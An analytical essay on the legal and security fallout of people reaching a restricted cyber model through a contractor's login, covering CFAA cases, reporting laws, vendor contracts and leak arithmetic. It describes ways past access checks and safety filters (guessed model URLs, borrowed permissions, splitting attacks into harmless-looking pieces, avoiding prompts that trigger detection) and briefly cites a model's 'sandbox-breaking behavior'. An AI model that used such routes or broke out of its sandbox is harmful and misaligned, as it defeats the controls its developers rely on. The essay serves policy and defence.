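In the United States, people who knowingly use a restricted model through a contractor's login, without the developer's permission, are probably committing a crime. It is less clear whether the contractor is committing one, because courts have not settled whether entering part of a computer that has no technical barrier counts as breaking in. No AI law in force in April 2026 clearly required Anthropic to report unauthorised use to an authority if it involved no theft of the model's weights and no proven harm.

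The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its broadest provision punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The provision covers practically every computer connected to the internet. The basic offence carries up to a year in prison, and aggravating factors such as a profit motive can raise the maximum to five years. Prosecutors do not have to prove harm, so the fact that the Discord group only made simple websites would not be a defence.

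### The sergeant and the licence plate

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate for about $5,000 in an FBI sting. He logged in to the police database with his valid credentials, although his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and he received 18 months in prison.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by using valid access to get information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. An employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X breaks the law by taking something from Folder X, but not by taking something from Folder Y for a bad reason. The Court called this test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Van Buren was allowed to open licence-plate records,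 so he did not exceed authorised access. The Court added that the government's reading would have made criminals of employees who read the news on a work computer against company rules.

The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers close a gate or whether contracts and workplace policies do too. Zhao (2023) criticises the Court for leaving unclear both what the gate is and what counts as an attempt to bypass it. Another footnote may help answer the question, according to commentary in the legal publication Lawfare. The Court noted in that footnote that its reading fits the Act's ban on trafficking in passwords, which suggests that a login is the usual kind of gate.

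### The guessed iPad addresses

The best-known case about guessed web addresses began in 2010, when the telephone company AT&T had its login page fill in iPad owners' email addresses for them. The server looked up each email address using the serial number of the iPad's SIM card, which was part of the web address. Daniel Spitler changed one digit of the number and got a stranger's email address. He wrote a program to try more numbers, Andrew Auernheimer helped him improve it, and in four days it collected 114,000 email addresses. Auernheimer told journalists about the flaw and gave one of them the list.

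A New Jersey jury convicted Auernheimer of conspiracy to violate the CFAA and of identity fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the conviction in *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2014) because he was tried in the wrong state. The two men had worked from California and Arkansas, and the servers were in Texas and Georgia. The court therefore never ruled on whether guessing the addresses was a crime.

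The court hinted at a view in a footnote, observing that the prosecution had offered no evidence that the program got past a password or other code-based barrier, and that the program had collected information AT&T "unintentionally published". The footnote concerns New Jersey's computer-crime law, not the CFAA, and the judges said they did not need to decide the point, though defenders of people who guess addresses like to cite it. *Consenting to Computer Use* (2016) lists guessing URLs and sharing passwords among the acts whose legality courts and scholars sharply debated.

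The AT&T case also differs from the reported access to Claude Mythos Preview. AT&T's page responded to any browser that identified itself as an iPad's, while the Discord group reportedly needed a contractor's permissions as well as a guessed URL.

### The contractor who guesses a model's name

In the earlier example, Dana, a contractor with permission to use only the public model Heron, guesses the address of the restricted model Osprey and gets an answer.

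A prosecutor would argue that Osprey was off limits to Dana, like Folder X. Van Buren was allowed to search the database he misused, but Dana had no right to use Osprey for any purpose. The developer had announced that only chosen organisations could use it, and nobody had given her the address, so she had to guess it.

Her lawyer would reply that the gate was up, because the gateway could have refused her request but answered it. If her account had permission to use every model, the lawyer would say, she only ignored an instruction about which ones to try. The lawyer might add that *Van Buren* refers to information "located" in part of a computer, whereas the model's answer did not exist until Dana asked for it. I find this last argument weak, because she may have had no permission to use the computers running Osprey.

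The outcome could therefore depend on how the developer built its access checks. An account-wide permission helps Dana most. Her position is worse if she reached Osprey through a testing tool with wider permissions than hers, because she used the tool's authority to get something her own account could not. It is worst if she exploited a flaw to get someone else's key. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* treats stealing and using a password as the standard case of access without authorisation. Anthropic's August risk report described vendor workers using a flaw to get an API key, probably in the case Bloomberg reported. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case on those facts than on the story of a guessed address.

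Intent matters too. A contractor who honestly believed that "Anthropic models" included the new one would have a good defence. That defence would be harder to make for someone whoَ avoided certain prompts so as not to be detected, as Bloomberg's source said the group did.

### The friends who use the contractor's login

Now suppose Dana gives her login to her friend Eli. Orin Kerr, a law professor who argued Auernheimer's appeal, proposed a test for such cases in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016). If a computer requires a login, access is unauthorised unless the user is the account holder or the account holder's agent. Kerr restated the test in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), comparing a shared password to a house key given to an employee to feed the owner's pets. If Eli logs in to fetch a test result that Dana needs for work, he may be her agent. If he logs in out of curiosity about Osprey,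 he is acting for himself and has no authorisation.

Eli's lawyer would cite the Third Circuit's *NRA Group, LLC v. Nicole Durenleau* (2025). Durenleau, an employee of a debt-collection company, was at home with COVID and needed a password for an urgent task. With her permission, her colleague Jamie Badaczewski logged in as her and emailed her a spreadsheet of passwords. All of this broke company rules, and the company sued both women. The court ruled for them, holding that, without evidence of code-based hacking, current employees do not violate the CFAA merely by breaching workplace computer policies.

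That ruling helps a contractor's colleague more than a stranger on Discord, because Badaczewski was herself an employee with access to the company's systems and was helping with its work. The court distinguished two earlier cases. In one, outsiders "akin to hackers" got an employee to share protected information. In the other, a contractor logged in after being dismissed, which could matter in the Mythos case if the worker's contract had already ended.

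The law on this is still changing. The Third Circuit issued an amended version of its decision on 7 October 2025, according to *Gates Down* (2025). That December, the employer asked the Supreme Court to suspend the decision's effect, arguing in *Application to Recall and Stay Mandate to Justice Alito* (2025) that the Third Circuit had narrowed the CFAA against its plain wording.

Federal courts in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, follow a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), that court held that a platform may shut out a third party even if users willingly gave it their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that carrying on after a cease-and-desist letter counted as unauthorised access. A developer that finds Eli using Dana's account should therefore cut him off and tell him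 in writing to stop. If he then finds another way in, he can hardly claim that he thought he had permission.

Eli might instead send his prompts to Dana for her to type. A recent Ninth Circuit ruling suggests that he could then deny having accessed anything. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant shopped on Amazon at users' request, and won an injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit vacated it on 4 August because of doubts about who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen stresses that the court decided only that these facts did not establish access by Perplexity, and did not decide the question of authorisation. Eli could still face a conspiracy charge if he and Dana had agreed to use Osprey without permission and her own access was a crime.

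The CFAA also has a separate offence of computer fraud, with an exception that fits this kind of case well. The offence does not apply if the offender gets only the use of a computer and that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year. At Mythos Preview's later prices, $5,000 buys 40 million tokens of output. A few friends making simple websites might use less than that, but a script running all day might exceed it.

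Prosecutors can also choose not to bring a case, and since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told them not to charge good-faith security research. The Discord group would struggle to qualify because its members reportedly wanted to play with new models and used this one for two weeks. Someone who found the fault, sent one harmless request to confirm it and told Anthropic at once would have a much better claim.

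### How British law differs

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is easier to apply to a model reached through a guessed URL, because the prosecutor does not have to show that the person got past a barrier. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

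In 1999 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the case of an American Express employee who could open any customer's account but had permission to open only those assigned to her. It ruled that permission to see some accounts did not extend to others of the same kind. By that reasoning, permission to use Heron would not cover Osprey, even if the developer had set up its gateway carelessly.

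The law can also punish people who mean well. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, and fined him £400. He had donated to a tsunami appeal, become suspicious of its website and changed the web address to test it. British courts could try someone over access to Mythos Preview only if the case had a significant link with the UK, and nobody has reported one.

### Has anyone faced charges or a lawsuit?

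No criminal charge, lawsuit or regulatory action over the access to Mythos Preview has become public. Prosecutors may have investigated without announcing it, and Anthropic may have settled privately with the vendor or the workers.

Several lawsuits that sound related concern other matters. The class actions against Mercor are about personal information stolen from that company. In June 2026 a legal-technology firm sued the US government over an export order that had made Anthropic disable two later models, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Case Filed Against Claude Over Usage Of 'Mythos'* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that a software company called Mythos has sued Anthropic over the name.

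Anthropic could itself sue under the CFAA if it had lost at least $5,000. Fifty hours of an investigator's time at $100 an hour would reach that figure, though the defendants might dispute which costs count, since *Van Buren* describes "loss" in terms of technological harm. A lawsuit would oblige Anthropic to reveal how its access controls worked, which may be a good reason not to sue.

### Which incidents must a developer report?

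California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Anthropic has also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act.

| Rule | Applied in April 2026? | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Does use without weight theft or proven harm count? |
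|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, in force from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Apparently not, in the amended version |
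| EU AI Act | Yes, since 2 August 2025, but fines only from August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that signed | The same providers, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Arguably, if the breach is serious |

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, including copying them, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion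 in damage. The definition would not cover strangers using a restricted model for two weeks to make websites.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a reportable incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, including its definition of an incident, but kept the 72-hour reporting deadline. Even the original wording might not have covered the Mythos case. Anthropic could have argued that harmless prompts were not evidence of increased risk, though a regulator could have replied that the flaw in the access controls was.

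The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unauthorised use is not on the list, but the Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach" and gives theft of weights and cyberattacks as examples. A cautious lawyer might therefore report the use of a dangerous model through a stolen key. Another might argue that the Code only explains how to report the incidents defined in the Act, and that nobody had suffered any of the listed harms. The Act's duties also apply only to models placed on the EU market, and it is unclear whether a preview for a few dozen organisations qualifies.

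If the access had been reportable under all three sets of rules and Anthropic had learned of it on 21 April, it would have had to report it by 24 April in New York, by 26 April under the EU's Code, and by 6 May in California. Anthropic published its fuller account on 14 August.

Other reporting laws would probably not have required a report. Data-breach laws mostly protect personal information, and nobody has said that the group obtained any. US stock market rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but Anthropic was not listed in April.

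Lawmakers have a reason to keep the definitions narrow, because criminals use stolen keys to AI models constantly and an office that received a report about each case would soon stop reading them. A duty to report only the misuse of models that a developer has withheld as too dangerous for general release would produce far fewer reports and cover the cases in which a failed access check matters most. The EU could do this by stating in its Code that unauthorised use of such a model is a serious breach.

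### What a vendor contract can add

A developer can require a vendor by contract to report misuse, so it doesn't need a new law to find out. The contract can also provide a remedy where the CFAA may not. In *Durenleau*, the Third Circuit pointed employers towards claims for breach of contract, fraud and negligence when staff seriously break computer rules.

The most urgent term in a contract with Larkfield, the vendor that tests Osprey, is prompt notice. The contract should require Larkfield to phone a named security contact at the developer within, say, 24 hours of suspecting misuse. If the deadline runs only from a confirmed breach, Larkfield may spend a week investigating while strangers use the model. Uber's driver data was stolen after Fireworks AI discovered it had been breached but before Uber knew. Larkfield's subcontractors need the same deadline, or they may be slow to tell Larkfield.

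The contract should also require Larkfield to keep its logs for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and hand them over within hours of a request. Otherwise, Larkfield's lawyers may want to negotiate first. The contract can protect the privacy of Larkfield's staff by limiting requests to accounts that can reach Osprey.

Audit rights let the developer check whether Larkfield does what it promised. An annual questionnaire is cheap but provides little evidence of this. It is more useful to let the developer choose ten accounts without notice and ask who uses each one, on which device and for which task. The developer should pay for routine audits, and Larkfield should pay for any follow-up needed after a failed one.

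The contract should name each person who may use Osprey and require Larkfield to report departures the same day. It should also state that permission covers only the listed models, even if requests to others work. This would make it much harder for Dana to say she thought she was allowed to try others. It would not settle the criminal question, since courts may decide that a contractual limit alone does not make access unauthorised when the gateway allowed it.

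A liability clause is harder to write. If Larkfield's staff let strangers use Osprey, the developer can add up the computing costs and the investigators' hours, but it cannot easily put a price on the danger. Vendors commonly limit what they owe to about a year's fees. If Larkfield earns $400,000 a year from the contract and an incident costs $3 million, a cap at that level leaves the developer with $2.6 million of the loss. Under unlimited liability, a small vendor would go bankrupt before paying, and careful ones might refuse the work, so a higher cap backed by insurance is more realistic.

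Larkfield should not simply pass these penalties on to its testers. A temporary worker who expects to lose a month's pay for reporting a mistake has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the developer then learns about it later or from a newspaper. The contract can require Larkfield to protect anyone who promptly reports an accident or a fault, but still let it dismiss people who deliberately share access. If Dana then opened Osprey by accident, Dana could close the window and report it the same afternoon without being penalised.

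## Can a model be kept to a few dozen organisations?

Contracts and criminal law may deter some people from passing on a restricted model, but sceptics doubt that a developer can confine one to its approved users when there are thousands of them. David Lindner of Contrast Security thought the Mythos leak was bound to happen because so many people at the approved companies had access. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that every company Anthropic added made a leak more likely.

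Steve Povolny of Exabeam agreed, at least in part. He expected a much larger group to get the model far sooner than Anthropic intended, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Mythos AI Leak Raises Alarm Over Offensive AI Security Risks*.

### Counting people

Lindner's claim about numbers is easy to model. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of passing it on, deliberately or by losing a key. The rate is invented, because nobody has published a real one. If people act independently, the chance that none of *n* people leaks is 0.999^n, so the chance of at least one leak in a year is

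1 − 0.999^n.

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average number of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |

If an announcement names 50 organisations and each lets 60 employees use the model, 3,000 people have access, so the third row applies rather than the first. Halving the rate at which people leak would lower the chance of a leak only from 95% to 78%. To reduce it to 5%, the developer would need a rate of about one leaker per 58,000 people each year.

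But the result depends as much on the leak rate per person as on the number of people. At a rate of 0.01% a year, the chance of a leak among 3,000 people would be only 26%.

The model also fits the April case badly. With 3,000 people and a rate of 0.1%, the chance of a leak on any particular day is about 0.8%, yet the Discord group reportedly got in on the first day. That may have been a coincidence, but more likely the risk is highest at launch, when people are most curious. Lindner also probably didn't count contract evaluators like the one in Bloomberg's account. When an access check is missing, *n* includes everyone whose account can reach the restricted model, whether or not the developer intended it. Anthropic's feedback platforms alone had roughly 50,000 contractors. If a fault opened a restricted model to a tenth of them, the chance of a leak within a year would be over 99% at the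 same rate.

### What the assumption of independence hides

People at one company share tools, passwords and managers, so their leaks are not independent. In the extreme case, all 60 users at a company leak together or not at all. The chance of a leak among the 3,000 people is then the same as for 50 independent users. It falls from 95% to 4.9%, but each leak exposes 60 accounts. Real companies are somewhere in between. A shared supplier can link the risks of different companies too, as when the OpenCode breach exposed keys belonging to many teams.

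Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%, which still averages 0.1%. For 3,000 people, the chance of a leak is 26% at the lower rate and 99.7% at the higher one, which averages 63%. So if we are unsure how careful people are, we can call a leak likely but not inevitable.

The formula also leaves out how much damage each leak does. The chance of a leak is 95% with either vendor account from the earlier example, but three leaks a year would expose 12.6 billion tokens with the loose account and 6 million with the tight one. Caps, expiry dates and segmentation therefore reduce the damage even if they don't stop anyone from sharing a login.

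A developer deciding whether to admit more organisations can learn more from the average number of leaks than from the chance of at least one. Anthropic roughly quadrupled its list of organisations in June. With 60 users at each, that would raise the chance of at least one leak only from 95% to almost 100%, but it would raise the average number of leaks from 3 to 12.

### Does China already have it?

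Lindner gave no evidence for his remark that China already had the model. He seems to reason that a well-funded intelligence service can do whatever amateurs can. That is a fair reason to think China could have got in, but it doesn't show that China tried or succeeded. The Discord group also had a member who already worked for a contractor, an advantage that money doesn't immediately buy.

The leak formula assumes that people slip up at random, so it can't be used to judge whether spies, who choose their targets and keep trying, have gained access to the model. The lack of any public report is also weak evidence that they haven't. Amateurs who talked to a journalist used the model for about two weeks before the story came out, and professionals would not have talked. Logs tracing requests to a state's known machines would be better evidence, as would an attack containing code that investigators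 could match to the model's recorded answers, but nobody has published either.

### Three earlier leaks

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, by giving the weights to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The files spread by torrent, with users' computers passing pieces to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta sent takedown requests but could not recall the model. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

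In January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" put an unknown model on Hugging Face, and its quality soon attracted attention. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. It was an old Mistral model, built on Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its numbers were stored less precisely so that it could run on cheaper hardware. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy, though Mensch did not say whether Mistral found the source that way. Mensch didn't ask for the model's removal and only suggested that the poster might consider attribution. Mistral apparently had no plans to take it down, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

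In November 2024, hundreds of artists had early access to OpenAI's video generator Sora. A group of them, angry at OpenAI and accusing it of using them for publicity, put a working connection to Sora on Hugging Face for anyone to use (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). OpenAI closed the connection after about three hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Artists briefly leak access to OpenAI's Sora video generator* (2024). To do so, it apparently had to suspend all the early users, including those who had kept to the rules.

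| Model | Who had permission | What escaped | Could the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers | Weights | No |
| Miqu, 2024 | A few early customers | Quantised weights | No, and Mistral apparently did not try |
| Sora preview, 2024 | Hundreds of artists | Use of the model | Yes, after about three hours |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 50 organisations, plus Anthropic's own workforce | Use of the model | Probably, after about two weeks |

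Whether the developer could recover depended on what it had shared. Meta and Mistral had given outsiders the weights, so one dishonest or careless recipient could make the loss permanent. In April, Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the Mythos access a "minor hiccup" compared with theft of the weights.

OpenAI responded quickly in large part because the leakers wanted publicity and announced what they had done. The Discord group stayed quiet because it wanted to keep its access.

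Four cases are not enough to estimate how often restricted releases leak. Previews that stayed private rarely make the news, and undetected leaks don't, so a list of famous leaks could make restricted releases seem either more or less likely to leak than they are.

### Is a head start enough?

A developer can justify a restricted release even if a leak is likely, as long as the restriction only has to last until defenders have fixed the most dangerous flaws. One practitioner quoted by Security Magazine described a race to harden systems before attackers could use Mythos Preview. A short restriction is also easier to maintain. At the invented rate, a group of 3,000 people has a 22% chance of a leak in the first month and a 53% chance in the first three months. If there is a leak, defenders lose their lead only if it reaches capable attackers.

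Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If that is right, leading models would ordinarily have reached its level around November 2026, which gives a rough idea of how long its lead might last.

After flaws are found during those months, someone still has to write the patches and users have to install them. Attackers can also use a published patch to locate the flaw. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows kernel flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Organisations that take weeks to install updates could therefore be worse off after a disclosure than before it.

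There is good evidence that defenders used the time. By 21 April, the day of Bloomberg's report, Mozilla had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these are rated critical or high severity.

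Repairs seem to have gone more slowly. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the number of flaws. The share of flaws fixed may be higher, since one patch can fix several flaws and a company can repair its own systems without releasing a patch. The totals come from only 33 reports, and the organisations classified their findings differently, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Even so, experts cited in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also consider repair the bottleneck.

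A head start also doesn't let defenders find every bug, because a stronger model finds some that the last one missed. Mozilla worked on Firefox with successive Claude models all year, and its engineer Brian Grinstead said each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, he told Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November, found at least 81 more "novel" vulnerabilities in the same browser.

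Counts of discoveries can't show whether the head start worked, because they leave out what attackers did. A better test would record when defenders found each serious flaw, when a patch came out, when most users had installed it and when the first attack came. The delay was worthwhile if attackers with comparable models mostly rediscovered flaws that users had already patched. It achieved little if they mostly found new flaws or attacked before most users had installed the patches. Researchers could also compare break-ins at approved organisations with those at similar ones without access, allowing for Anthropic's choice of many large companies with strong security teams. No study of either kind appears to be public.

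### One model with two sets of safeguards

By the autumn, Anthropic had stopped trying to limit its best cyber model to a few dozen organisations. In June it had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same way in September.

Fable's filters block tasks such as writing exploits, and an older, weaker model answers instead. A stranger who gets a prompt past the filters may be able to use capabilities meant for Mythos users, without finding a hidden model or using someone else's login. Protection now depends on the filters rather than the access check, and one cleverly worded prompt can get through even when the filters block others. The developer can tighten the filters for everybody once it sees how they failed, but it has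 far more people to watch.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. To show what each tier permits, Anthropic ran another model, Opus 5.5, on the attack benchmark CyScenarioBench, with 50 trials per setting. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the main results.

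| Access | Who can get it | Result in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anyone | All blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 46 blocked at some point, 4 succeeded |
| Red Team | Organisations that test systems with permission | None blocked, 34 succeeded |
| Specialized | A small group testing systems such as power grids, vetted with the US government | Treated as having no safeguards, with a 67.6% success rate |

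These results suggest that a thief with a Defense login would succeed in 8% of such attacks and one with a Red Team login in 68%, practically the same as with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some Red Team requests, such as those to deploy ransomware. The figures are only a rough guide because the benchmark has just ten challenges and the model tested was not Mythos. A patient intruder might also divide an attack into harmless-looking pieces.

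The tiers make sense under the leak model because many people can hold logins that are worth little to a thief, while the developer guards the valuable ones more closely. Red Team members need a phishing-resistant login and controlled credentials, and their applications take a few weeks, compared with a few days for Defense.

Access has widened since then. On 28 October Interact Software, which makes workplace intranets, announced that its security team had access to Mythos 5.1 (*Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1 and judges the safeguards to be as robust as before. Companies on its Enterprise plan can now use Mythos 5.2 without joining the Cyber Verification Program, through a product that scans code and tracks repairs. On 30 November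 Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector teams on a government cloud service (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, has had two tiers since August. The higher tier, Red, offers a less restricted cyber model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). The lower tier, Blue, is for ordinary defensive work. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a limited number of Red customers.

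OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats its general flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. If so, someone who gets past Astra's filters still doesn't have OpenAI's best model for cyber tasks, whereas someone who gets past Fable's filters has the same model as Mythos. The access check on GPT-6 Cyber therefore matters more, and OpenAI has added identity and account requirements and closer monitoring of risky requests. It says "thousands" of security professionals are in Daybreak. Only some of them have Red access, but Lindner's arithmetic applies to OpenAI's programme as a whole as much as it does to Anthropic.

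OpenAI is also trying to speed up repairs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes one tool that investigates flaws and drafts patches for engineers to review, and another that tests whether a patch stops the exploit.

### Defenders left outside

Restricting access also keeps out honest people. In April, the practitioner in Security Magazine expected attackers to target organisations outside the approved 50, especially the unusual operating systems in industrial equipment and connected devices. Lindner thought smaller companies would suffer most. Neither had data, but small firms often have nobody to run a security programme or apply for one.

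The newer schemes have reduced this problem but not removed it. Independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense tier but not for Red Team, however good their record. Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA. Ordinary programmers also run into the filters. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

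Money can help some of them. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A small water company may need training and support more than subsidised access, because it could otherwise receive a long list of flaws and have nobody to fix them.

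Organisations outside the United States may face another obstacle. OpenAI has already given its cyber models to NATO, the EU's cyber agency and several national agencies, according to its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. But a foreign electricity company that wants Anthropic's Specialized tier must pass a review involving the US government, and a company in a country with poor US relations will probably have to defend its grid with other tools.
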